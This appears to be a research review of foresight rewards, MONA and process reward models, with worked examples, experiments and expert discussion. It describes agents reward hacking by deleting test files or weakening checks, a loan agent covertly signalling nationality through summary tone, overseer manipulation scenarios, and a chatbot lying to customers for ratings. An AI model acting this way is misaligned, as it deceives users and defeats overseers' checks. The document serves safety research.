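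None of the studies described here trained an agent on human forecasts of its individual steps at several horizons, or asked people to judge long transcripts of an agent's work. The Freeciv method suggests one way to begin. Researchers could stop an agent partway through many tasks, ask overseers to score several possible next actions, and then let the agent continue many times from each one. They could repeat this for tasks lasting an hour, a day and a week to measure how often overseers pick the wrong action and how much each mistake reduces later reward.

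## Whose future actions a forecast should assume, tested on loan applications

If researchers stopped an agent partway through a task and let it continue many times from each possible next action, as suggested above, they would learn how much each action is worth when that agent does the rest of the task. The results might be quite different if someone else took over, so somebody has to choose which continuation policy the forecaster assumes.

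Suppose a coding agent must speed up a slow program, and its reward depends on how fast a test script runs at the end. It has three possible first steps. It can store the results of a repeated calculation, which is routine. It can restructure the program's data, a long job that the agent could finish but the overseer could not. Or it can delete the largest files from the test script, which is the first move of a hack. None of these earns an immediate reward, and the agent can alter the script only at this first step.

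| First step | Overseer finishes the task | Present agent finishes it | Policy with the highest measured reward finishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store repeated results | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Restructure the data | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Delete the large test files | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

All nine numbers can be correct even though the best action differs between columns. A myopic agent would learn the routine step from the first column, the restructuring from the second and the hack from the third.

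The second column also changes as the agent learns. The agent hasn't yet learned to exploit a shortened script. But if it ever encounters one, writing a program that is fast only on small files will earn reward immediately, so even myopic training will teach it to do that. From then on, an accurate forecast for deleting the files is 1.0. An overseer who keeps updating exact forecasts as the agent changes repeats the policy improvement described earlier, each time from a better starting policy. In small problems, this is a standard way to find the full-horizon optimum. Filan made a similar point to Lindner: if the foresight reward is the exact action value of the measured reward, the agent learns the same behavior as it would from ordinary reinforcement learning. MONA protects against a hack only if the forecaster fails to foresee the measured reward it would bring or refuses to reward the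 hack.

### Six ways to construct the forecast

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce a foresight reward, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| Construction | Who finishes the task | Results that the overseer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer predicts their own continuation | Overseer, in imagination | None |
| Overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | Agent, in imagination | None |
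| Overseer delegates the prediction | Either, in the predictor's imagination | None |
| Overseer completes the task | Overseer | Simulated or real |
| Agent completes the task in a simulator | Agent | Simulated |
| Overseer replays the agent's real results | Agent | Real |

In the safest construction (the first column of the earlier table), the overseer imagines finishing the task alone and rewards the agent's action if it would help. The agent gets no credit for setting up anything only it could exploit, but for the same reason it gets almost none for the restructuring.

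In the next construction, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be right in many cases, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without watching what the agent does. People can often judge a plan they could not have devised or carried out, so the agent can earn approval for the restructuring if the overseer understands why it would help. A hack can also earn approval if the overseer expects its payoff and mistakes it for real progress.

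An overseer who cannot understand the agent's plan can delegate the prediction to a research team or a prediction market. The agent can then use any plan that the delegates understand, but the overseer has to trust them to forecast what the overseer cares about.

Below this point in the ranking, the score comes from results instead of predictions. If the overseer actually completes the task after the agent's first step, in a simulator or for real, a hack can affect the score only if the overseer might complete it. But people can complete a hack without noticing. An overseer who inherits the shortened test script might make an ordinary improvement, run the script and get an excellent time. The agent would then learn to delete the files and to leave the task in a state that nudges the overseer towards the next move.

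If the agent completes the task in a perfect simulator, its incentives are close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect simulator protects slightly against hacks, because a hack gets no reward if it relies on something the simulator lacks. For instance, if the simulator always used the original test script, the agent would have no reason to shorten it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a designer could just as well run ordinary reinforcement learning in the simulator.

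In the lowest-ranked method, the overseer lets the agent finish in the real environment, observes the final reward and calculates each step's score as a full-horizon algorithm would. This amounts to ordinary training and has no safety benefit.

The options in the ranking differ both in who continues the task and in whether the overseer sees results. Farquhar and colleagues ranked a prediction market that assumes the agent will continue above an overseer who finishes the task personally, so they evidently considered seeing results the greater danger. They argued for this order but did not measure it, and they left a full comparison to later work. They did test one forecast against one kind of simulated result.

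### The loan task

In Loan Applications, a language model handles requests for a $5,000 loan in two steps. It first summarizes the application, and then accepts or rejects it after reading only the summary. The designers do not want the applicant's nationality to affect the decision, but the data reward the model for using it. Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications as follows:

1. They drew the applicant's income at random and set expenses close to it, sometimes above and sometimes below.
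2. They labelled the application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise.
3. They reversed the labels of a random 30% of applications.
4. They made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" label English.

Cash flow therefore predicts the correct label 70% of the time, and nationality predicts it every time. A decision that matches the label earns 1 and any other earns −1, so the best average reward from cash flow alone is

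0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4,

while a model that uses nationality can earn 1.

A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash rates each summary from 0 to 10 on how strongly it mentions or alludes to nationality, and the summary loses up to 1 point of reward based on that rating. This penalty serves as the foresight reward in this task. The full-horizon agent and the MONA agent receive the same penalties and the same rewards for decisions, but only the full-horizon agent's summaries also earn credit for the decision that follows.

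Both agents soon avoided the penalty almost entirely. The MONA agent's decisions earned roughly 0.4, the most it could earn without using nationality. The full-horizon agent earned far more, because its summaries had come to convey nationality through their tone, without mentioning it.

To confirm this, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each application and kept the correct label the same. The reward for a model that decided purely by nationality would fall from 1 to −1, while the reward for one that decided purely by cash flow would stay at 0.4. The full-horizon agent's reward fell sharply and the MONA agent's hardly changed. The result held over five training runs for each method.

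The penalty seems to have had little effect. In one run, the team accidentally reversed its sign, so the agent gained reward for mentioning nationality. The full-horizon agent still conveyed nationality covertly instead of stating it in its summaries, probably because the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that cutting the link between the decision and the summary removes the incentive for this hack. It is much weaker evidence about forecasts, since a penalty for mentioning nationality hardly predicts whether a summary will lead to a good decision.

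Filan asked why the MONA agent's summaries were useful when nothing rewarded the agent for making them informative. Lindner replied that the applications contained only about five to ten relevant facts and the summaries had no length limit, so the model could repeat nearly everything. He expected worse results with long applications and short summaries. The remedy would be to add a second rater that judged whether the summary contained the information needed for a good decision. That judgment would be much closer to a real forecast. The team had expected to need a rater like this and was surprised that it didn't.

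Filan also doubted that the MONA agent was completely safe. Even if nothing rewards the summary for revealing nationality, nationality might affect its wording by accident, and the second step gets more reward if it detects this. Lindner agreed that this might happen with stronger training. He thought an accidental signal was more likely here, where a single yes-or-no fact is enough, than in tasks where a hack requires more information.

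### Letting a frozen model finish

The team then replaced the rater with real continuations, known as roll-outs. The agent wrote a summary, and a frozen model, one no longer being trained, made the loan decision. The reward for that decision became the summary's foresight reward. Training remained myopic, so it gave the agent no incentive to cooperate with its later self.

The hack still returned, and the agent's loan decisions changed when Farquhar and colleagues changed the applicants' nationality. The frozen model had never learned a code, but it reacted to a summary's tone as any reader might, and the agent learned to vary the tone by nationality. The frozen model's output then depended on nationality, though the model did not detect it. Letting an overseer complete the task carries the same danger, and here the frozen model took the overseer's place.

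The roll-out had turned a two-step hack into a single-step one, which myopic optimization does not prevent. Under the original rules, a summary with a hidden signal earned nothing until a later decision used it. With the roll-out, the summary earned the whole reward by itself.

A causal influence diagram, which has arrows from causes to effects, shows this more formally. Farquhar and colleagues use a criterion from earlier work, that an agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action through that thing to its reward. In MONA, one path runs from the action through its immediate result to the forecast. Later states and rewards are not on any path to the present step's reward, so the agent has no incentive to control them. A roll-out adds a path from the summary through the frozen model's decision to the reward, so the agent has an incentive to control that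 decision even though another model makes it.

The frozen model also helped to show how the ordinary hack had developed. Farquhar and colleagues took summaries from different stages of training and compared the agent's own decisions with those of the frozen model:

learned decision advantage = (agent's reward − frozen model's reward) / agent's reward.

If the agent earned 0.8 and the frozen model earned 0.6 from the same summaries, the advantage would be 0.25. The advantage is low when almost any reader would do as well as the agent, and it rises as the agent learns something special about reading its own summaries. Under full-horizon training, the advantage began low and gradually rose. At first the agent apparently relied on how an untrained reader reacts to tone. Later it developed a signal that it could read better than the frozen model could, and only this later signal needed coordination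 between the two steps.

The MONA agent's advantage was about 50%, although it used no hidden signal. It wrote neutral summaries and learned to make better decisions from them, so a high advantage alone does not show that an agent is hacking.

### Seeing the reward but not the route

A forecast without roll-outs can go wrong in the same way if the forecaster predicts the high reward and fails to see where it comes from. This is the partial understanding that Filan warned about, and he calls it the "middle zone of knowledge". In the example of the slow program, deleting the large test files might receive these scores:

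| What the forecaster foresees | Score for deleting the files |
|---|---|
| Neither the fast result nor the reason for it | 0.3 |
| The fast result but not the reason for it | 1.0 |
| Both | 0 |

Better foresight can therefore make training less safe. Suppose the overseer averages the scores of a large panel. A share p of the panel foresees the fast result, and a share q of those people also sees the reason. The average score is

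0.3(1 − p) + p(1 − q) = 0.3 + p(0.7 − q).

If q is below 0.7, the hack's score rises with p. With q at 0.05, the score is about 0.63 if half the panel foresees the fast result and 0.95 if everyone does, which beats the restructuring's 0.9. With q at 0.2, the score never exceeds 0.8. A modest number of people who recognize the trick can therefore protect the panel if they give it a very low score and their colleagues don't persuade them otherwise.

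A prediction market lacks this protection if it pays traders for predicting measured reward. In the loan task, a trader who expects the decision to depend on cash flow would predict an average reward of 0.4. A trader who notices the hidden signal, and expects the agent to use it, would predict a reward closer to 1. This second trader profits by bidding up the price and has no reason to explain the signal to the overseer, who then rewards the summary for its high price. Farquhar and colleagues use this case to illustrate the danger of delegation. Lindner noted that a market might still work if none of its traders thought of the hack, so recruiting more skilled traders could make the problem worse.

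The overseer could instead ask traders to predict the verdict of a careful later review. A trader who expected the reviewers to catch the hack would bid its price down. But if the hack would fool the reviewers too, its price would still be high.

Lindner doubted that people who think through the consequences themselves would often be in the middle zone. He found it hard to think of cases where people would predict the result well but be bad at seeing how it would come about.

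Filan described a case in which the agent hands part of its task to another optimizer, such as a computer program, a company or a person with instructions. The overseer can reasonably expect the optimizer to reach its target but may have no idea how, so it may not foresee the harm if the optimizer's methods turn out to be harmful. Filan added that a ban on creating optimizers would be hard to apply because so many ordinary things count as optimizers, including a conversation with a friend.

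Lindner accepted the example. In his view, an overseer who approves a step because it has the right target is in effect giving the outcome reward early. He called this the key problem in choosing a foresight reward and said the team had no general solution.

The example suggests that the middle zone may be more common than Lindner expected. People routinely rely on experts and organizations whose methods they cannot follow, and judge them mainly by whether they usually get results. An overseer who judges an agent's plans the same way will be most confident about the results of the plans whose steps are hardest to follow.

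### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo's 2020 example of the book that turns out to be propaganda for AI raises a further problem, because imagining the future can affect the overseer's judgment. An overseer who imagines the rest of the book in enough detail may be swayed by the propaganda and score the opening paragraph higher. Training then reinforces planning such propaganda before anyone has written it. In the causal diagram, the imagined book lies on a path from the paragraph to its reward, so the agent has an incentive to control what the overseer imagines.

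An overseer might try to stay safe by imagining only that the book will contain some propaganda, without filling in the details. Ngo replied that the overseer would still have to know whether the propaganda made the book sell. He also thought that forecasts too coarse to reproduce a manipulative text would be too coarse to train a capable agent. For example, an overseer who rewards an agent for making a particular bolt for a rocket has to know months ahead that the rocket will need it. Ngo thought that engineering generally depends on finer detail than persuasion does.

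He supported this with a piece of mathematics. Let M(s, a) be any step reward, including a foresight reward. Now define a new reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × the highest M(s′, a′) available in the next state.

M is the optimal action value for an agent trained over the full horizon on R. For example, suppose the best action now scores 0.9, the best action in the next state scores 0.7 and γ is 1. R is then 0.2, and adding the 0.7 still to come gives 0.9. Myopic training on M and far-sighted training on R therefore have the same optimal behaviour, so myopic training is not safe in itself. Any protection has to come from how the overseer arrives at M.

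The equation doesn't show that foresight rewards are useless, because calculating R requires M first, and an overseer who already has good foresight rewards gains nothing by converting them. Designers usually start from rewards that measure results. If such a reward overrates a result, it also encourages every earlier step that leads there. An error in M raises the score of only one action in one state, so a long hack normally needs a series of errors that all favour it.

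Lindner agreed with Filan that under some foresight rewards, the best possible policy would include a multi-step hack. But he argued that training changes an agent gradually, while Ngo's story seems to begin with an agent that already plans far ahead and wants to manipulate its overseer. For training to produce such an agent, its early, clumsy attempts at manipulation would have to score higher than honest work, and Lindner expected most of them to look strange or useless.

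Filan answered with a story that he admitted was unrealistic. An AI system that makes chemicals finds one that is slightly toxic to the brain and makes people feel good. The overseer imagines taking it, imagines approving of the result while woozy, and therefore approves now. A slightly stronger chemical scores slightly higher, and so on, though the system never planned anything. Lindner did not dispute the logic, only how often a step that looks good now would happen to set up a hack. He also thought that an overseer who watches a simulation of themselves taking the chemical and then praising it would be more suspicious than one who rates it after taking it.

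Much depends on how the overseer imagines the future. The overseer in the story mistakenly treats their own future approval as evidence that the result is good, which training or written instructions could discourage. Ngo's overseer is simply open to persuasion, without making such an obvious mistake. MONA lets the agent explain an action before the overseer scores it. An explanation would help with the rocket's bolt, but it may also distort the overseer's forecast, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can make single-step hacks more likely.

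### Prover policies in mathematics

Researchers who train language models to solve mathematical problems face the same choice of continuation policy, mainly because they want faster learning. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, score each step of a solution by how much it raises the chance that a separate model, the prover, will reach the correct answer from there. The score, A_μ(s, a), is the step's advantage under the prover's policy, μ. They train the model, whose own policy is π, to favour steps with a high

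Q_π(s, a) + α × A_μ(s, a),

where α sets the weight of the prover's score. If the model served as its own prover, the second term would be α(Q_π − V_π). Since V_π doesn't affect the ranking, the prover's score would add no new information. The prover has to differ from the model that is learning.

It also has to be of suitable strength. A very weak prover fails after almost any step and a very strong one succeeds after almost any step, so neither can tell a good step from a bad one. One kind of prover that Setlur and colleagues consider makes K attempts with the original model and keeps the best. If the model succeeds with probability p after a given step, this prover succeeds with probability

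1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

Suppose the model succeeds 10% of the time after a useful step and 2% after a useless one. With four attempts, its chances of succeeding at least once are about 34% and 8%, so the gap widens from 8 points to 26. On an easy problem, where the chances are 90% and 80%, four attempts raise both to nearly 100% and the gap almost disappears.

Setlur and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning with these scores was five to six times more sample-efficient than training on final answers alone, and over 6% more accurate. They also found that a prover could improve the learning model even when the prover was weaker. This fits the earlier point about overseers, since a continuation policy can help rank steps even if it performs worse than the agent.

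*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* uses a very different continuation, in which the model stops reasoning and answers at once. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) train models that reason at length before answering, and they score each stretch of reasoning by how much it raises the chance that this immediate answer is correct. A stretch that raises the chance from 40% to 55% earns 0.15. This discourages reasoning that makes no progress, but it can also undervalue preparation. A model that has just set up a calculation may be no more likely to answer correctly right away, even if finishing the calculation would soon solve the problem.

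Neither score is a foresight reward in MONA's strict sense, because both depend on whether a continuation reached the right answer. They belong with the simulated results in Farquhar and colleagues' ranking. Even in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, a prover that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning counts as a success, so a step that makes this more likely will earn a positive score.

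## Step scorers trained on outcomes, from mathematics to web agents

Scoring a step with a prover is slow because the prover has to finish the task several times for every score. It takes less compute to score a large collection of solutions this way once and train a model to predict the results. A model that scores the intermediate steps of a solution is called a process reward model. If its score estimates the chance of later success, it is also a foresight model, trained on outcomes instead of human forecasts.

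### Math-Shepherd

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, built such a scorer for mathematics. Earlier scorers had relied on people to mark each step, which was expensive. Wang and colleagues instead defined a good step as one that can lead to the right answer, which a program can estimate:

1. Two language models each write 15 solutions to every training problem.
2. For each step of each solution, another language model, the completer, continues from that step to a final answer eight times.
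3. A program compares the eight answers with the known correct one and labels the step.
4. The scorer learns to predict the label from the problem and the solution so far.

This produced about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 270,000 for MATH, a set of harder problems.

A soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer, so five out of eight gives 0.625. The soft label estimates the step's action value under the completer's policy. A hard label is 1 if any completion reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues trained their scorer on hard labels because they fitted standard language-model training, and found that soft labels worked about equally well.

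They also marked 160 steps by hand to check the labels. With four completions per step, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. More completions made the hard labels less accurate, because a bad step then has more chances to reach the right answer by luck. If each completion from a bad step has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer, at least one succeeds in 34% of cases with four completions, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels as the number of completions grew.

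Wang and colleagues then trained two models with PPO, giving a reward after every step. For comparison, they trained the same models with a learned reward for the whole solution. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model and test | Before | Reward for whole solution | Reward for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
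| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |

The step rewards therefore added 0.8 to 2.4 points over the simpler reward. The scorer can also help choose among finished solutions. When the trained Mistral model wrote 256 solutions per problem, a vote weighted by the scorer reached 89.1% on GSM8K and 43.5% on a 500-problem sample of MATH.

### AgentPRM

*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to agents that shop on a simulated website, follow instructions in a grid world or craft items in a text game. Marking steps as right or wrong works less well in these tasks because an agent that clicks the wrong button can go back, and a step that looks wrong may be necessary, such as leaving a page to log in before posting a comment.

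Their scorer predicts a step's promise, which is its action value. Training penalises errors in promise and also errors in progress, the change in promise from one step to the next. Suppose the true promise is 0.4 before the agent logs in and 0.6 afterwards. A scorer that predicts 0.5 both times and one that predicts 0.5 and then 0.7 are both off by 0.1 at each step. Only the second gets the progress right, so it receives a smaller penalty.

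Xi and colleagues also avoided the extra completions. They sampled 16 attempts at each task and trained the scorer towards a mixture of its own later predictions and the actual result. This is temporal-difference learning, which relies on later predictions usually being better informed. When they labelled steps with fresh completions instead, they needed 1.9 times as many tokens for the shopping task and 2.8 times as many for the grid world, and the scorers were slightly worse.

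They tested the scorer mainly with beam search, in which the agent proposes several actions at each step and pursues the ones the scorer rates highest. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter model with the widest search. The first column shows the same model without a scorer, after training on its own successful attempts.

| Task | No scorer | Scorer for whole attempts | Promise only | AgentPRM |
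|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (shopping) | 48.0 | 57.0 | 54.5 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 64.5 | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| TextCraft (crafting) | 36.0 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 56.7 |

Each test had only 90 to 100 tasks, so the small lead in the grid world is weak evidence, but the leads in the other two tests are substantial. Xi and colleagues also used the scorer as a reward for PPO in the grid world and the crafting game, where the agent improved more steadily than it did with the other scorers.

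### Step scores from two versions of a model

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed that a scorer can learn to judge steps from labels for whole solutions. A language model assigns a probability to any text. They compared the probabilities from a model in training, π, and a fixed reference model, π_ref, and defined the reward for a solution as

r = β × log(π(solution) / π_ref(solution)),

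where β sets the scale. Training raises this reward for correct solutions and lowers it for incorrect ones. Since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per step. Each term serves as the reward for its step.

The running total up to a given step estimates the step's action value. More exactly, it equals

β × log(average of e^(r/β)),

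where the average is over the reference model's possible completions. This kind of average gives extra weight to the best completions. At very large β it becomes the ordinary mean, like a soft label, and at very small β it becomes the maximum, like a hard label. If five of eight completions have a reward of 1 and the rest 0, then β = 1 gives 0.73.

Yuan and colleagues argue that hard labels overestimate a step's value, and that soft labels underestimate it because the completer often fails on difficult problems. Whether a soft label is too low depends on which policy continues from the step, since the same label can be accurate for a weak completer but too low for a stronger agent.

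Their scorer picked correct solutions more often than their own version of Math-Shepherd did, and it used less than 1/38 of the training data. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve it further.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to agents with a method called iStar. In each round, the agent makes several attempts at a task, and a program or another model sorts them into better and worse ones. The scorer learns to rate the better attempts higher. A step's reward is β times the logarithm of the scorer's probability for the action divided by the previous agent's probability for it. If the scorer gives an action a probability of 0.3 and the previous agent gave it 0.2, the reward is β × log 1.5, or about 0.41β. Training combines this reward with a score for the whole attempt, and alternates between updating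 the scorer and the agent.

Adding iStar to the learning algorithm raised the success rate from 77.4% to 86.5% on WebShop and from 86.3% to 91.7% on a visual puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. It also improved goal completion in simulated conversations by up to 48%.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, went further and trained no scorer at all. Developers often train a language model by reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. The best policy under this penalty is

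π\*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) × e^(A\*(s, a)/β),

where A\* is the optimal advantage, with the penalty counted as part of the return. Taking logarithms gives

A\*(s, a) = β × log(π\*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)).

Anyone with both versions of the model can therefore calculate what Oh and colleagues call the progress advantage. The equation holds even when websites or users respond unpredictably, because an action's advantage averages over the possible responses.

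Oh and colleagues used this score to choose among eight attempts, predict failures and find the step at which a group of agents went wrong. It beat scorers trained for the purpose on several of these tests, but they did not use it as a training reward. The equation assumes a perfectly trained model, which real models only approximate. Because they chose the best way of combining token scores for each task, their results may somewhat overstate how well the score works.

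### How a hack gets into the labels

All these methods learn from some judgment of the final result, so they also learn that judgment's mistakes. Suppose a coding agent can either take a sound step or quietly weaken the checks on its program. After the sound step, five of eight completions pass the checker, and all five programs work. After the agent weakens the checks, seven of eight pass, but only two work.

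| Estimate | Sound step | Weakened checks |
|---|---|---|
| Soft label | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| Yuan and colleagues' average, β = 1 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Hard label | 1 | 1 |
| Share of programs that work | 0.625 | 0.25 |

A scorer trained on the soft labels learns to score the hack as progress. Hard labels produce a tie here, but they would favour the hack on a problem where all eight honest completions fail. Collecting more completions only makes the wrong labels more precise, because the error is systematic.

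Myopic optimization does not prevent the hack when the scorer is trained on outcomes, because the scorer's forecast includes the later reward from the hack. In the bug-fixing example, the overseer scored loosening the tests at only 0.1 because it did not look useful. A scorer trained on outcomes might score it at 0.875, and a myopic agent would then learn it as readily as any useful step.

Farquhar and colleagues cite Math-Shepherd as an example of step feedback that MONA should not use, because outcome labels can give a step a high score even though nobody judged whether it was a good idea.

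A fixed scorer still offers slightly more protection than roll-outs at scoring time, which credit a hack the first time it works. The fixed scorer credits a hack only if its training data included something similar. iStar loses this protection because it retrains the scorer on the agent's latest attempts, so if a few hacked attempts pass, the scorer learns to give them higher scores. The progress advantage has the same weakness. If reinforcement learning raises the probability of weakening the checks from 1% to 5%, that action scores β × log 5, or about 1.6β.

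### When outcome labels are harmless

Outcome labels cannot teach a step scorer to reward hacking if the agent has no way to game the outcome check. In Math-Shepherd, a program compares each answer with an answer key that the model cannot change, though a lucky guess can still give credit to a bad step. The outcome check is also secure in a board game with fixed rules, where winning is exactly what the designer wants. In such cases, a step that raises the chance of success is useful even if no person can explain why.

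Most of the gains described above come from tasks of this kind. The simulated shop, grid world, crafting game and box puzzle all calculate success by fixed rules that the agent cannot change. The results are good evidence that outcome-trained scorers make agents more capable, but they don't show what happens when the checks are weak. The conversations in iStar are an exception, since a language model judged whether the agent had reached its goal, and an agent might learn to get a favorable judgment without reaching it.

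### Exploiting the scorer itself

Even if nobody can game the final check, an agent can learn to produce steps that the scorer overrates, because the scorer only approximates that check. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that step scorers often help to select solutions, but that using them to train a model may lead to severe reward hacking. They suggest that the scores are noisier than outcome rewards, perhaps because there are too few labelled steps. Rewards for outcomes alone sometimes work better in training.

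A model can exploit a step scorer by writing more steps. Math-Shepherd gave a score of 0.99 to a solution's opening step, which only named an unknown quantity. If training adds up the scores, ten harmless steps at 0.9 each total 9 points and twenty total 18, so the model has a reason to pad its solutions. This is the positive circuits problem again, and designers can prevent it in the same ways, by rewarding changes in value or by training myopically.

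Search can also exploit a scorer, even when the agent isn't trained on it. Xi and colleagues used a scorer for whole attempts to guide a small agent's beam search on WebShop. The success rate fell from 19.5% to 8.0% when the search kept eight actions and expanded eight, instead of two of each. With the promise-only scorer, a larger agent's success rate fell from 59.0% to 54.5% when they widened the search from four to eight. They suggest reward hacking or false positives as possible causes. Results with AgentPRM kept improving in the same tests, so better training can at least delay the problem.

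Wang and colleagues saw a similar decline with 7-billion-parameter scorers, where the selected solutions got worse as the number of candidates grew. With 70-billion-parameter scorers, the selected solutions got better. These results fit the idea that search finds solutions the scorer overrates, but neither team examined the selected solutions closely enough to separate exploitation of the scorer from ordinary error.

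### Keeping hacks out of the labels

The most direct remedy is to audit the outcomes before labelling the steps. In the coding example, five of the seven programs that passed after the agent weakened the checks do not work. If an audit catches each of these with probability d and relabels it as a failure, the average label for weakening the checks becomes

(2 + 5(1 − d)) / 8.

This falls below the sound step's 0.625 once d exceeds 0.4. An imperfect audit can therefore work, but occasional spot checks are not enough. If auditors inspect one pass in ten and catch every false one among those, the label is still 0.81. With a penalty, spot checks at that rate could suffice, but each caught false pass would have to count as less than −3 for the sound step to score higher.

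The evidence for auditing is indirect. Yang and colleagues report that in mathematics, labels from sampled completions are often worse than human labels, and that a filter combining the two improves them. But they studied ordinary errors, and a hack that fools the auditors would still pass the audit.

Another option is to let a trusted, weaker agent complete the task, hoping it will not carry out the hack. The loan experiment is evidence against relying on this, because the hack returned even when a frozen model made the decision. A weaker agent can also make the labels worse. Suppose it writes two passing programs out of eight after the sound step, but still gets seven out of eight past the weakened checks after the hack. The hack's lead over the sound step then grows from 0.25 to 0.625. Weaker completers also make labels less accurate in general, since Wang and colleagues got better labels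 from larger ones. A weak agent helps mainly against hacks whose later steps it cannot perform.

Restoring the original checks before each completion would be more useful. The label for weakening them would then fall to 0.25 in the coding example. This requires the designer to know which parts of the environment the agent might change, so it protects only against hacks that someone has thought of.

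If the overseer makes its forecasts before seeing any results, training on them keeps information about outcomes from leaking into the reward. A hack then scores well only if the overseer, or the model that imitates the overseer, wrongly rates it as progress. Heath's learned overseers in Camera Dropbox did not test this, because their labels recorded whether behaviour actually led to the hack.

Human labels can produce good scorers, though the comparisons are mixed. Wang and colleagues' scorer did better on MATH than one trained on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels. They attributed this partly to having four times as much data, and partly to PRM800K's use of solutions by GPT-4, which differed from those of the models in the test. By contrast, *FreePRM* (2025) reports that a scorer trained on PRM800K did better than its own, which was trained without step labels. But people who label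 mathematical steps mostly judge whether each step is correct. A forecast also has to distinguish a correct step that helps from one that leads nowhere, and these comparisons do not show how well people can do that for an agent's work.

Step rewards can also come from expert demonstrations, without an outcome checker. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes StepAgent, which infers step rewards from what experts did and trains the agent on them. If no expert used a hack, the demonstrations provide no evidence for rewarding it, but the agent may also learn little about good steps that the experts never took.

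However its training labels are produced, the scorer has to keep up as the agent changes. Before the model was trained with reinforcement learning, choosing solutions with Math-Shepherd's scorer solved 37.3% of the MATH sample, against 35.1% for a majority vote over the answers. After training, the scorer did worse than the vote, 41.1% against 42.3%. Wang and colleagues thought the original scorer had become too weak to supervise the improved model.

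Retraining the scorer on the agent's latest attempts corrects this kind of drift, but it can also teach the scorer to reward new hacks. It would be safer to audit a sample of recent attempts first and compare the scorer's predictions with the results. In the coding example, the scorer would predict 0.875 for attempts that weaken the checks, while the audit would find that only 25% of the programs work. The designer could then stop training and correct the labels before the scorer learned from more of these attempts.

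## Advice rated before its results are known

Step scorers trained on outcomes can learn to give hacks high scores, which is why Farquhar and colleagues keep outcomes out of the foresight reward. But an overseer who judges an action beforehand may get much of their information from the agent. For example, a customer who asks a shopping chatbot for advice may know little about the products except what the chatbot says. If the customer rates the conversation before the goods arrive, the chatbot can earn a better rating by exaggerating.

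Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured the damage that rating advice before its results are known can do, and proposed a remedy called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. A language model simulates what happens after the conversation, and the rater sees the result before judging the advice. The final version appeared in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026.

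They compared the remedy with ordinary RLHF, in which people rate the advice right after the conversation. This rating works as a foresight reward because the rater has to guess how well the advice will turn out.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues define the customer's utility, U, as the discounted sum of the customer's own rewards after the conversation:

U = the sum of γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) from t = k to t = k + N.

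The conversation ends at step k, N is the number of further steps that count, and the actions are the customer's, such as buying a television. Let z be the customer's state of mind at the end of the conversation, including any new beliefs about the products. EU(s, z) is the utility to expect if the world is really in state s and the customer acts on z. Then:

- Foresight value = the sum over all states of b(s | z) × EU(s, z), where b(s | z) is the probability that the customer gives to state s.
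- Hindsight value = the sum over all states of P(s | w) × EU(s, z), where P(s | w) is the probability that the simulator gives to state s, based on its own information, w.

Both formulas contain z because the customer acts on it. In the foresight value, z also determines what the customer believes, so the chatbot can raise this value by changing those beliefs.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on sale has it. The chatbot claims that Option A does, and the customer, now 90% sure of this, buys it. If a suitable purchase at the lowest price is worth 1 and an unsuitable one is worth −1, the foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. A simulator with access to the true resolution assigns the purchase a value of −1.

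| Chatbot's answer | Customer's decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A has 8K | Buys A | 0.8 | −1 |
| No option has 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

Training on the foresight value favours the lie over the truth, and training on the hindsight value does the opposite. Liang and colleagues saw this in one of their test conversations, where the chatbot trained on immediate feedback falsely claimed that two of the options had 8K and the one trained with simulated hindsight said that none did.

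### Shops, restaurants and courses

The three settings were a shop, a restaurant guide and an online course platform. Each had ten categories, such as laptops, Japanese restaurants or data science courses. For every conversation, a program chose a category and created three options, each with a price and eight features. A feature could be present, absent or unspecified, so there were 3⁸ = 6,561 possible descriptions per category. The chatbot saw the descriptions, but the customer saw at most the prices and had to ask about everything else.

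Liang and colleagues calculated utility from what the customer needed and chose:

- Buying nothing is worth 0.
- Buying an option that fails the requirement is worth −1.
- Buying an option that meets it is worth the lowest price of any suitable option, divided by the price paid.

Someone who pays $1,400 when a $1,000 model would have met the requirement therefore gets 0.71.

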